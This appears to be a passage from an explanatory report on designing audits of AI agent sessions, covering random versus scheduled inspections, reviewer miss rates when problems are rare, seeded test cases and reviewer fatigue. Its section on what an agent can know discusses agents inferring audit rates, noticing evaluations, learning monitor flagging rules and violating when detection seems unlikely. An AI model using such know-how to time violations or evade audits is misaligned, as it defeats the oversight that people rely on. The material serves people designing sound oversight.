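Suppose someone in the example organisation is tempted to bypass an approval step for a payment, and the penalty is 30 times the gain. Bypassing the step is worthwhile if the chance of detection is below 3.3%. With 25 weekly audits of irreversible sessions, the chance is 4.4%, so this person complies. If the organisation halves those audits after six months without incidents, the chance falls to 2.2% and bypassing the step becomes worthwhile.

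The record was clean partly because of the audits. If people know that the organisation cuts audits after each quiet stretch, they can lower their risk of being caught by behaving well for a few months. A switching rule that rewards clean runs has the same weakness. Setting a minimum number of audits limits this weakness. At 20 audits a week, the chance of detection would be 3.5%, and this person would still comply.

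If audits occur at random at a constant rate, the audited system gains nothing by waiting, because an audit is as likely next week as this week, whatever has happened before. *Statistical Constraints* (Rossi, Prestwich and Tarim, 2014) calls such a plan "memoryless" and shows how to build one when inspectors are scarce. Its example has ten sites, each due for 25 inspections in a year, and five inspectors available on any day. The program accepts a plan only if the gaps between inspections at each site pass a statistical test for the exponential distribution, which describes waiting times between events that occur at a constant rate. It also allows no gap longer than 36 days. This cap makes the plan slightly less random, because staff at a site that has gone 35 days without an inspection can tell that one is due. The example organisation can avoid most of this work by drawing each week's sessions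 independently of earlier draws.

Inspecting at a constant random rate can also be the cheapest form of deterrence. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality changes over time and depends partly on its effort. The firm earns more when its reputation is good, and an inspection reveals its current quality to the public. Effort is profitable only if an inspection is likely to come soon enough, because the firm discounts future income and its quality may change again before then.

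Suppose that the discount rate and the rate at which quality changes add up to 1 per year, and that effort costs half of what it would earn if an inspection followed immediately. Inspections at fixed intervals then have to happen at least every 8.3 months, or about 1.44 times a year. At a constant random rate, an average of one a year is enough. Fixed intervals require more inspections because they give the firm much more incentive than it needs just before each date, while random inspections keep the incentive at the required level all the time.

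### When predictable reviews are better

Random timing is inefficient if the main purpose is to learn something, because the inspector may return the day after an inspection, when there is little new to find out. Varas and colleagues show that periodic reviews are best when the inspector values information highly and the firm needs little extra incentive. They give the example of aircraft, which undergo some checks every 400 to 600 flight hours, while restaurant hygiene inspections are typically random.

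When both purposes matter, the best policy in the model can combine scheduled and random inspections. The inspector leaves each firm alone for a set time after an inspection, then visits some firms immediately and the rest at a constant random rate. For AI agents, the organisation could schedule a review after each model update, when it has most to learn, and audit at random between updates.

The cheapest schedule also depends on the type of work. Suppose that a failed inspection ends a project. If the work is mainly to prevent a breakdown, as in guarding a nuclear plant, neglect makes the project more likely to end before a distant inspection takes place. A distant inspection therefore does little to deter neglect, and random timing is cheapest because the next inspection could always be soon. If the work is mainly to search for a breakthrough, neglect tends to prolong the project, so a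 distant inspection still deters neglect and regular dates are cheapest.

These results assume that an inspection always reveals past neglect. If an inspection can miss the evidence, that is a reason to space inspections out, because a second one soon after a clean one is unlikely to reveal anything new. When neglect greatly increases the risk of a breakdown, the best schedule is to wait a fixed period after each inspection and then choose the time of the next one at random. Much of AI agents' work resembles maintenance in this sense, since the serious problems are things that should not happen.

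Predictable audits can also help when there are too few to deter violations everywhere. Varas and colleagues cite work by Lazear, who concludes that monitoring should be predictable when it is very costly and random otherwise. If the example organisation announced that all 80 audits would fall on the 400 irreversible sessions, the chance of detection in those sessions would be 14%, enough to deter anyone facing a penalty of more than about seven times the gain. The other 19,600 sessions would then have no random audits, which would remove the weak deterrent there and the only evidence about what the monitor misses. The organisation should therefore not move all its audits to the irreversible sessions.

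In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) find that periodic inspections achieve the maximum compliance when the inspectee can voluntarily disclose lapses. The inspector suspends the cycle while a self-reported lapse lasts. An organisation whose teams reliably report their agents' mistakes has less need for surprise audits.

The same choice arises when outsiders inspect AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. Predictable visits give a company time to prepare, and unannounced ones are standard in other industries. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes. They would accept periodic reviews as a temporary measure where continuous assessment is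 not yet possible.

### When missed audits suggest a weak inspector

So far, we have assumed that the inspectee knows the inspection rate. In practice, people often have to infer it from how often auditors appear. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) analyses how this uncertainty can undermine deterrence even when the inspector is trying as hard as possible.

The game has a firm and an inspector, and neither knows the other's type. The firm either always complies or violates when it would gain from doing so. The inspector is either constrained or functioning. A constrained inspector has a low, fixed chance of auditing in each period, while a functioning one can raise that chance with more effort but never make an audit certain. In each period, both sides see one of three results: no audit, a clean audit or a finding. An audit can miss a violation. A finding ends the relationship.

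A period without an audit is evidence about the inspector, though not about the firm, because a constrained inspector misses more audits than a functioning one. In one of Lukyanov's examples, the inspector is initially as likely to be constrained as functioning, and audits in 2% of periods if constrained or 80% if functioning and making full effort. The table shows what the firm should expect after each further missed audit if a functioning inspector would have made full effort throughout. The last column repeats the calculation for rates of 12% and 70%, which have the same average at the start.

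| Missed audits in a row | Chance that the inspector is constrained | Expected chance of an audit | The same with rates of 12% and 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 41% | 41% |
| 1 | 83% | 15% | 27% |
| 2 | 96% | 5% | 18% |
| 3 | 99% | 3% | 14% |

If the firm cared only about the current period, it would violate whenever the expected chance of an audit was below 22%. In the original example, the expected chance falls below this level after one missed audit. A functioning inspector still audits 80% of the time, but the firm no longer believes it is facing one. Extra effort cannot correct this belief until an audit takes place. Lukyanov calls this combination of full effort and weak deterrence a capacity trap.

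After two missed audits, a single clean audit would help deterrence by raising the expected chance of another audit from 5% to about 51%, because constrained inspectors so rarely manage one. But it may weaken deterrence later, because it also makes the firm seem more likely to comply, which gives the inspector less reason to keep auditing. If the inspector initially gives a 5% chance that the firm always complies, and expects any other firm to violate, one clean audit raises that chance to 34% when audits catch 90% of violations.

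The last column of the table shows why a higher floor helps. With rates of 12% and 70%, a missed audit is weaker evidence of the inspector's type, and even a constrained inspector audits often enough to matter. The expected chance of an audit stays above 22% after one missed audit and falls below it after two. This favours spending an audit budget on a modest number of audits that take place even in a bad quarter, rather than on a larger number that depends on everyone being available.

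Lukyanov also proves that a higher floor with the same starting average can reduce total losses if detection prevents enough harm relative to its cost and behaviour stays the same over the period compared. The reduction may be small. In a numerical example, the higher floor lowers the expected loss over two periods from 12.965 to 12.944. The comparison leaves out the cost of building the extra capacity.

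The trap arises only under certain conditions. The constrained inspector must audit less often than a functioning one making little effort, or else a missed audit might not suggest weakness. Both sides must be able to tell a clean audit from no audit, and they cannot do this from a list of findings alone. The firm must also be sufficiently likely to violate when it would gain from doing so. The model assumes that a finding ends the relationship, whereas an organisation that finds a problem in an agent's work will often repair it and carry on.

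Even when these conditions hold, the theorem gives only a number of missed audits that is certain to be enough. In the example, that number is 61 if the players value the next period half as much as the current one, 575 if they value it 90% as much, and 9,892 if they value it 99% as much. If a period were a month, 575 missed audits would take almost 48 years. Violations may begin much sooner, but the theorem doesn't show when they will start or how often the trap occurs.

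In the model, firms that violate survive longer under constrained inspectors, because functioning inspectors catch them. In another of Lukyanov's examples, the share of surviving violators with constrained inspectors rises from 98.0% to 99.7% in two periods. When organisations are compared from outside, a long record without findings may therefore be partly a result of weak inspection, so the number of completed audits should appear next to it.

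### Following the data after a finding or a quiet stretch

A finding can have the opposite effect to a missed audit. Dilmé and Garrett (2019) study residual deterrence, the deterrence that remains after a public enforcement success. If the example organisation finds that a team bypassed an approval step and tells other teams, those teams have fresh evidence that audits happen and have consequences. Deterring people from knowingly causing problems may therefore take fewer audits in the weeks after the announcement than in a quiet stretch months later. Switching rules still raise the audit rate after a finding, because the organisation needs to learn how far the problem has spread. A good result in those weeks does not prove that the lower rate would have been enough.

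The effect depends on people hearing about the finding. If the audit team corrects the problem privately, the organisation learns something but nobody else has a reason to change their behaviour.

Many organisations go further and adjust the audit rate continuously as new data arrive. Che and colleagues model this for conditions that change without anyone noticing. In their model, the world switches between a safe state and a risky one, and opportunities for violations arise only in the risky state. Detecting a violation shows that the state is risky. If monitoring finds nothing, the estimated risk falls, but not below a certain level, because the state may have become risky again.

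In the first model, violations are a fixed response to opportunities, and monitoring doesn't deter them. Suppose the state is risky half the time, and a risky state produces four violations a month. Each violation causes a loss of 1 unless it is stopped. Full monitoring stops them all and costs 1.5 a month. Without any data, the expected loss from not monitoring is 2 a month, so full monitoring is worthwhile.

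Now suppose a manager follows the data and monitors only when the current expected loss exceeds the cost of monitoring. The threshold is a 37.5% chance that the state is risky, because 37.5% of 4 is 1.5. When the estimate falls to that level, the manager reduces monitoring to about 27% of full intensity, which is just enough to keep the estimate there. But at that estimate, monitoring and not monitoring have the same expected cost, so the total is still 1.5 a month and using the data has saved nothing. The estimate never falls far enough for stopping to save money, because the information that would lower it comes only from monitoring.

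The best policy also takes into account the value of what monitoring reveals about the future. Under this policy, monitoring is relaxed at a lower estimated risk and some monitoring continues after that, at a cost here of less than 1.5 a month. If violations are rare enough, however, the best policy is eventually to stop monitoring. The model also changes if information arrives in other ways, such as customer complaints or witness reports. Adjusting monitoring to the data can then be worthwhile even for a manager who considers only the present, because the estimated risk can fall, or rise again, without monitoring.

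When people can respond to monitoring, the value of information also helps deter violations. An inspector who wants to learn monitors more than the immediate benefit justifies, and people who expect this violate less. This extra monitoring has part of the effect of Maschler's commitment. With full commitment, the inspector could deter every violation in this model by monitoring slightly above the threshold.

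This advantage disappears if people see the same detection data as the inspector, because they can violate more when the data suggest that monitoring will be low. Che and colleagues find that the best policy then does no better than ignoring the data. But Lukyanov's model gives a reason to let people see that audits take place. An organisation can therefore publish its audit floor and the number of completed audits, while keeping its current risk estimates and the selected sessions private.

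### What an AI agent can know and lose

An agent needs some information about the audit rate to respond to it. In the example deployment, reviewers audit sessions after they end, so nothing during a session shows whether a reviewer will read it. An agent that starts each session without memory of earlier ones also cannot count missed audits, which rules out the kind of learning in Lukyanov's model. It might still learn the rate from an internal document, an instruction, an audit log it can open, or text in its training data.

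Models can sometimes notice that they are being evaluated and behave differently. This is a problem for seeded cases or staged tests that look artificial, but less so for random audits of ordinary sessions, which look the same whether or not a reviewer reads them later. To keep it that way, the organisation can draw the sample only after the sessions have ended and store the audit plan where agents can't access it. It also needs to keep the monitor's flagging rules from agents, since an agent that knew them could infer which sessions people are sure to see.

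Penalties are harder to carry over to AI agents. A person can lose a bonus or a job, and a firm can lose its licence. After an audit finds a problem, an organisation may retrain an agent, withdraw its permissions or replace it. These measures work as penalties in an inspection game only if the agent's choices depend on what will happen to it or to later copies of the same model. The game doesn't describe an agent that simply makes a mistake, because that agent has no gain to weigh against a penalty.

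If an agent did make such choices, the 0.28% chance of detection would be a weak deterrent. The agent would have to lose more than 350 times as much from being replaced as it gained from one violation. But copies of a model may all follow the same pattern, so a finding in one session could lead the organisation to withdraw the model from every session. How much that prospect would deter the agent depends on its aims, which nobody can currently determine reliably, so it would be unwise to count on deterrence when setting the budget for ordinary sessions.

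Audits can also change an agent's behaviour without the agent knowing about them. If a developer uses audit findings to train the next version, the problems that reviewers recognise may become rarer, while the problems they miss stay as common or replace the ones they catch. Monthly findings would then fall, which would look like successful deterrence, but reviewers would be catching a smaller share of the remaining problems.

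Much of this section doesn't apply if the agent doesn't react to the audit schedule at all. A clean record from a period of frequent audits is still evidence about the agent after the organisation starts auditing less often, provided the other conditions, stability and visibility, also hold. Predictable timing does no harm either, so the organisation can announce extra audits after every update. It must still choose sessions at random within each group, because the upper bound on the problem rate depends on random selection.

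However, the people who choose the agent's permissions, write its instructions and decide whether to report its mistakes will still respond to the audit schedule. For irreversible actions, the audit rate is high enough to influence these people, so the organisation should keep it constant through quiet periods. For ordinary sessions, the choice between 80 audits and 55 makes little difference to anyone's incentives, so the number can depend mainly on how long the organisation is willing to wait for a finding.

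## Keeping reviewers able to find rare problems

We have so far assumed a 70% hit rate in the example deployment. A quiet period can lower that rate even if the reviewers, their training and their hours stay the same, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence means the share of cases that contain a target.

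### Why people miss rare targets

Most of the research uses visual search, in which people look at a picture and say whether it contains a target. In the best-known experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30% when the share of pictures with a target fell from 50% to 1% (described in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*).

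People could miss more targets because they have become worse at telling targets from harmless objects, or because they now want stronger evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let H be the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate (the share of target-free cases in which the person reports a target) and z the function that turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

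sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

A higher d′ means the person separates targets from other things more reliably. A higher c means the person is more reluctant to report a target.

Suppose reviewers in the example deployment have a hit rate of 70% and raise a false alarm in 2% of clean sessions, which gives a d′ of about 2.6. The table varies the criterion and keeps d′ fixed. The calculations assume that 20 unflagged sessions a week are bad and that a colleague takes half an hour to settle each false alarm.

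| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Extra hours a week for 80 random audits | Average wait for a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50% | 0.2 | 25 weeks |
| 2% | 70% | 0.8 | 18 weeks |
| 5% | 82% | 2 | 15 weeks |
| 10% | 90% | 4 | 14 weeks |
| 20% | 96% | 8 | 13 weeks |

If reviewers drifted from the second row to the first, the change would be hard to notice, because they would waste less of their colleagues' time and seem more accurate while the wait for a finding grew by seven weeks.

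The drift is also a sensible response to rarity. If p is the share of bad sessions, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should report a problem only when the evidence is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely in a bad session as in a clean one. That ratio is 1 when half the sessions are bad and 999 when one in 1,000 is. This rule treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the ratio of 999 falls to about 1. An organisation can therefore counter the drift by making false alarms less of a burden for reviewers, for instance by letting them mark a session as "unsure" and pass it on without having to justify themselves.

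People also give up sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews eye-tracking studies. In these studies, people searching for rare targets looked at fewer objects before answering, took longer to reach the target and were less likely to recognise it when looking straight at it. The equivalent in an audit would be skimming the second half of a long session record.

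### How good the evidence is

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between low prevalence (1% to 30%) and medium prevalence (40% to 60%). People's criterion for reporting a target was much more cautious at low prevalence, by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, with an interval that includes zero. The criterion shifted more when the gap in prevalence was larger, and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners were not reliably less prone to the shift than novices.

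The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals favor striking results. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the studies are a likelier explanation. They could also get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

The more serious gap for audits is that most of the low-prevalence conditions had rates between 2% and 5%, and very few had rates below 1%. Audits of flagged sessions fall within that well-studied range if one flagged session in 50 (2%) is bad, but random audits, where perhaps one session in 1,000 (0.1%) is bad, fall far below it.

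In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's routine breast screening. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer remained rare in the radiologists' daily practice. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers in their daily work than in that session. Six readers is a small sample, but this study is probably the closest to an auditor's situation because trained readers were looking for rare targets in real work.

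### What researchers have tried

The effect has proved hard to reduce. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies in 2007, including slowing people down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one increased the detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. That remedy was to insert short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they had been right.

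Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether the extra targets could be scattered through the work instead. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar-looking Ls. One block had 250 ordinary trials without feedback, a tenth of which contained a T. Another had the same mix plus 50 extra trials with feedback. Half the students got the extra trials in a single burst, with a target in half of them. The others got them as "probes" spread at random through the block, with a target in every one. Both versions raised the hit rate on the ordinary trials by similar amounts, and false alarms stayed rare.

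The second experiment matters more for audits. People looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how often the probes showed each. When every probe showed the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in the third experiment suggested that this happened because the probes drew people's gaze towards shapes that resembled the usual probe. People did not search more of the picture or become more willing to accept an object as a target. The hit rate rose from 68% to 76%, mostly because there were fewer cases in which people never looked at the target.

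These gains are modest, given that probes made up a sixth of all trials in the first experiment and a quarter in the others. Even without the probes, targets were much more common than in an audit, so the gain might be larger where detection is worse to begin with.

Kunar and colleagues tried to change how much people cared by giving them feedback on their performance. Volunteers without medical training looked for cancers in 500 mammograms, 4% of which had one. After each block, one group read that most people missed 20% of cancers and that its own members were missing about 40%, a made-up figure. This group then missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback but raised more false alarms, and its ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without did not change significantly. It also reported the least motivation of any group. Another group was falsely told it was doing badly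 on both misses and false alarms. Its false alarms still rose, and its misses did not fall.

Honest appeals had mixed results. Signing a pledge to search carefully reduced misses among people looking for letters, but not among people looking for cancers in mammograms. A passage stressing that missed cancers lead to deaths reduced misses on the mammograms, without a detectable rise in false alarms. Each group had only 20 people, so the difference between the pledge and the passage could be chance. Still, telling reviewers what a missed problem would lead to is honest and easier than inventing bad scores, and reviewers who discovered that scores had been invented would have good reason to distrust every later score.

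Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and others in which the low-prevalence effect disappeared when people picked the object that most resembled the target, instead of answering whether a target was present. When Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second step asking whether the chosen object really was the target, the effect came back at that step. An audit form could still ask for the most worrying action in every session. A second person would then have something specific to check, but would face the same temptation to say no.

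### Feedback that makes targets seem rarer or commoner

Two of these results seem to conflict. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial makes the low-prevalence effect worse, with the criterion shifting almost one standard deviation more than it does without feedback. Yet bursts and probes, which come with feedback, reduce the effect.

The difference lies in what people learn from the feedback. On ordinary trials at low prevalence, feedback nearly always confirms that there was no target, which teaches people that targets are rare. Probes with feedback do the opposite, because each one shows people a target. Becker and colleagues' fourth experiment supports this account. Half the participants received no feedback on the probes and could not tell them from ordinary trials, but still got better at finding the letter that appeared in most probes. Feedback seems to have helped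 mainly with the letter that appeared in few probes, perhaps because it showed people the targets they had missed.

For an audit team, this means revealing seeded cases and not congratulating reviewers on each clean session. Nobody can confirm that an ordinary session was clean, but a dashboard that shows thousands of audits without a finding may have a similar effect to congratulating reviewers. The evidence on such summaries is thin. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of feedback given once per block, but all six estimates came from a single publication.

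Receiving no feedback can also distort judgement. In experiments where people sort items into categories and one category becomes rare, people without feedback start to put milder items into it, an effect called prevalence-induced concept change. Reviewers who no longer see serious problems might similarly begin to record trivial ones as serious, which would keep the rate of findings steady even as the agents improved. The effect has been weak or absent in search tasks. Having reviewers regrade a few old cases each quarter, using a written definition of a serious problem, would reveal any such shift.

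### Second readers and catch trials

Another way to catch misses is to have two people read each case. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared this with seeding at equal workload. With double reading, two students searched each image independently and a third settled disagreements. With seeding, one student searched each image, and the time saved was used for "catch trials", extra images that always had a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The researchers told the students about the catch trials beforehand because a hospital could not deceive its radiologists.

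Catch trials probably produced more hits than double reading, but with simulated tumours, false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity was about the same under both methods. Chen and Howe therefore advise against a clinical trial. An audit team might judge the result differently, because a false alarm in breast screening means a frightened patient and further tests, whereas in the example deployment it takes half an hour of a colleague's time. In the earlier table, a 20% false-alarm rate adds only eight hours to the 40 spent on random audits and shortens the wait by five weeks, provided that the colleague reaches the right answer.

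How much a second reader helps depends on why the first one missed the problem. Two readers who each find 70% of problems will together find 91% if their misses are random and independent, but still only 70% if they miss the same ones. *Errors in visual search* reports that misses of clearly visible targets seem to be almost entirely random, while hard-to-see targets are more often missed systematically. Studies of double reading have produced conflicting results on whether it reduces the low-prevalence effect at all.

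Even in the best case, double reading is a poor use of random audits. Reading 40 sessions twice takes as long as reading 80 once, but the average wait for a finding would be 27 weeks instead of 18. This trade-off doesn't arise for flagged sessions, because reviewers already read all of them. Reading all 120 a second time would take 60 hours a week and add at most one finding every two weeks, or about 120 hours per finding. That is a sixth of the reviewing time per finding in random audits, but it doesn't show what the monitor misses. The organisation could reserve second readings for flagged sessions with irreversible actions.

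Seeing a wrong verdict from the monitor can make reviewers more likely to miss a problem. Kunar and colleagues cite research on software that marks suspicious areas in mammograms. The software reduces the low-prevalence effect when it is right, but people miss more cancers when it is wrong. Reviewers doing a random audit should therefore not see that the monitor passed the session. Putting flagged and random audits in one unlabelled queue also gives reviewers less reason to treat the random ones as a formality.

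### Fictional threats at airports

Airports have used seeded cases for years. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener finds out immediately afterwards that the threat was fictional. Donnelly and colleagues mention one study of working screeners in which such images made up 4% of the total.

Threat image projection makes threats less rare and measures screeners' performance. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that at many airports, under European Union rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. At the airport they studied, screeners found 88% of the fictional threats.

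That figure probably overstates how well screeners detect threats, because many of the images looked unrealistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images, and 34% were rated unrealistic. Some showed a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, or one lying where no attacker would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images in which the system had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a threat inside a bag. If screeners caught the threat in every unrealistic image, they caught it in only 82% of the realistic ones. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, since those who do well on them also do well in a separate certification test.

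### A procedure for seeded cases

The example organisation could add four seeded cases a week to its 200 audits, which would take two reviewer-hours plus preparation time. In a quiet period, these would be the only serious problems reviewers saw, appearing in about one in 50 sessions. Matching the share of probes in Becker and colleagues' experiments would take 40 to 67 seeded cases a week, or 20 to 33 reviewer-hours. Taking those hours from ordinary audits would mean losing a fifth to a third of them, but raising the hit rate from 70% to 78% makes up for losing only a tenth. Four seeded cases a week are enough to measure the hit rate and might also improve detection.

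The seeding rate should stay constant. Evans and colleagues seeded slowly so that they could measure performance without changing it. Heavier seeding can change performance, so the measured hit rate applies only while that seeding continues. If an organisation seeds heavily for a month and then stops, a good score from that month doesn't show how well reviewers perform afterwards.

The variety of seeded cases matters at least as much as their number, because probes did not help people find the letter they never showed. The cases should cover each kind of serious problem the organisation worries about, such as unauthorised payments, deleted records, leaked data and false reports of finished work. Examples within a kind should differ too, but they don't have to match the real thing exactly. Wolfe's bursts worked even though they used different guns and knives from the ones people later had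 to find. Past incidents, including those at other organisations, are the best source of cases. It also helps to keep one kind of problem out of all training and feedback, and use it only to test whether reviewers can find something they have not practised on.

Two or three experienced people should independently agree that a case shows a serious problem before it is used to test reviewers. Otherwise, reviewers will lose marks over matters of opinion. Requiring agreement makes the set somewhat easier than reality, because experts agree most readily on clear cases.

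The seeded cases also have to look ordinary. The safest method is to edit a real, recent session, keeping its length, tools, dates and style, and to vary where in the record the problem appears. To test the result, reviewers who are not on duty can read a mixture of seeded and ordinary sessions and guess which are seeded, in a short rating exercise like the one at the airport. Some seeded cases should appear as flagged audits and some as random ones, since reviewers may catch problems at different rates in the two. One person outside the review team should keep the list of seeded cases.

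Reviewers should know that seeded cases exist, as the students in Chen and Howe's experiment did, but not when to expect them. The organisation should reveal each case as soon as the reviewer submits a verdict, and show where the problem was. This lets reviewers learn from a miss while they still remember the session. It also stops them from phoning a customer about a payment that never happened. The organisation has to wait until the end of the test to reveal cases of the kind kept out of feedback, so someone must intercept any report of them before others act on it. Seeded cases never count as findings or clean audits in calculations about real sessions.

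### The hit rate from 28 found out of 40

Suppose that after ten weeks reviewers have found 28 of the 40 seeded cases. The estimated hit rate h is 28/40, or 70%, but 40 cases leave a lot of room for luck. A standard 95% interval for a share, known as the Wilson interval, is

(h + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(h(1 − h)/n + 0.96/n²)) / (1 + 3.84/n)

With h = 0.7 and n = 40, this becomes (0.748 ± 0.150)/1.096, or 55% to 82%. The floor of 55 ordinary random audits a week assumed exactly 70%. For the same average wait, the organisation would need 47 audits a week at the upper end of the interval and 70 at the lower end, which is the end a cautious plan uses.

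| Seeded cases | Found | 95% interval for the hit rate | Time needed at four a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 40% to 89% | 2.5 weeks |
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% | 5 weeks |
| 40 | 28 | 55% to 82% | 10 weeks |
| 80 | 56 | 59% to 79% | 20 weeks |
| 160 | 112 | 62% to 77% | 40 weeks |

The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for cases that were easy to find because they looked artificial. If 13 of the 40 cases looked artificial and reviewers found all 13, they found only 15 of the other 27, or 56%. The organisation should also look at the score for each kind of problem. With ten cases of each of four kinds, a total of 28 could mean that reviewers found seven of each, or that they found ten, ten, eight and none. In the second case, they need training on the fourth kind.

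To notice a decline, the organisation needs a rule written in advance, such as acting whenever reviewers find 23 or fewer of 40. If the true hit rate is still 70%, a result that low happens by chance about 6% of the time. If the rate has fallen to 50%, the rule detects the fall 87% of the time. Comparing two batches by eye is less reliable, since even a drop from 28 to 20 out of 40 isn't statistically significant by the usual standard.

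Scores for individual reviewers are even less reliable. A full-time reviewer in the example would see about 16 seeded cases in ten weeks. A reviewer who finds 70% of seeded cases in the long run would find half or fewer of those 16 about 7% of the time, so an airport-style minimum of just over 50% would regularly send competent people to retraining. Pooling a year of results before judging anyone makes more sense.

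### When more reviewing makes things worse

Tired reviewers may miss problems, whether rare or common. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models how fatigue could affect a person who must approve an AI agent's risky actions. An automated guard scores each action and either allows it or sends it to the reviewer. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, called the capacity. Each further review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

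In the simulation, the best setting has the guard send the reviewer a moderate number of actions. If it sends too few, it lets dangerous actions through unreviewed, and if it sends too many, the reviewer is worn out by the time the dangerous ones arrive.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | If the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
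| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These figures come from a simulation, not a study of people. Turan chose the shape of the fatigue curve, and the result follows from that choice. The simulation used 125 actions picked to be difficult, two thirds of which needed approval or blocking, so it is little like a quiet period. The simulated reviewer also never rests. Real fatigue may be milder in some settings, since Kunar and colleagues cite a breast-screening study suggesting that clinicians may not lose vigilance as people do in laboratories.

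The model is more useful as a guide to the order of audits. In the model, more reviewing reduces safety only when the additional items come before more important ones. Each full-time reviewer in the example does 16 audits a day. With Turan's lowest capacity and a fresh start each morning, the last audit of the day would have an 88% chance of success and the average would be 97%. If the reviewer did 32 shorter audits, the last would have a 56% chance and the average would be 84%. The day's total detection would still rise by about 70%, because audits added at the end don't affect those already done.

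Reviewers should audit irreversible sessions first, while the reviewers are fresh. With 32 audits a day, a problem in either of the last two sessions would have only a 57% chance of being caught, whereas at the start of the day it would be almost certain to be caught. The organisation should spread seeded cases across the day, so that it can compare early and late hit rates and replace Turan's assumed curve with a measured one. If the rate drops sharply in the afternoon, spreading audits over more people would help more than adding audits. Shorter shifts won't necessarily stop a reviewer from approving sessions without reading them.

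### From pictures to session records

All the experiments with people described above used pictures or video. Airport screeners often decide in about six seconds, while an audit in the example takes half an hour. A screener can spot a weapon by its shape, but an auditor may have to remember an instruction from forty steps earlier to see that a normal-looking payment is a problem. Because of these differences, we can't use these experiments to estimate how far an auditor's hit rate will fall in a year without incidents.

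There are some reasons to expect an effect. Caruso and colleagues describe low-prevalence effects in matching unfamiliar faces and identifying cancerous blood cells, where judging what one sees is harder than finding it. *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* reports that people miss targets defined by a broad category more easily than specific ones, and "serious problem" is a very broad category. The reasoning about the criterion also applies to any yes-or-no judgement about something rare.

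Other differences could help the auditor. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that classic studies of vigilance used signals that appear briefly and vanish, whereas a medical image stays until the reader moves on. A session record also stays available, so an auditor can search it, reread it and ask a colleague about it. Reviewers who follow a checklist of specific questions may also be less affected than those who read for a general impression. An organisation could test this with its own seeded cases.

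An organisation could test whether reviewers miss more problems when problems are rare (the low-prevalence effect) by giving some reviewers four seeded cases a week and others twelve, with the same kinds of problem, and swapping the groups halfway. It would need about 120 cases at each frequency to have an 80% chance of telling a hit rate of 70% from one of 85%. At four a week that takes 30 weeks, so organisations with similar agents would learn sooner by pooling their results.

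## How review slackens after quiet periods

People may choose to check less even if reviewers stay just as good at noticing problems, because each check that finds nothing makes the next one seem less worthwhile. This affects both individuals who supervise an agent and organisations that decide how many inspections to pay for.

### Users who stop approving each step

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy used records from its coding agent, Claude Code, to measure how individuals change. Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to full auto-approval, and they could interrupt the agent while it worked. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops) among people with around ten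 sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users are not necessarily giving up oversight when they stop approving every step, because they still step in when something goes wrong. New users have little need to interrupt the agent, since they can refuse a bad step when asked to approve it. The conclusion is plausible for software, where people can run the result and test it. Anthropic notes that the shift from approving steps to interrupting may be slower, or take a different form, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

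The figures also fit less reassuring explanations. Once users stop approving steps, interrupting the agent is their main way to stop one, so interruptions could rise even if users were paying less attention. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more input. And people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before 750 sessions, so those who reach that point are a selected group.

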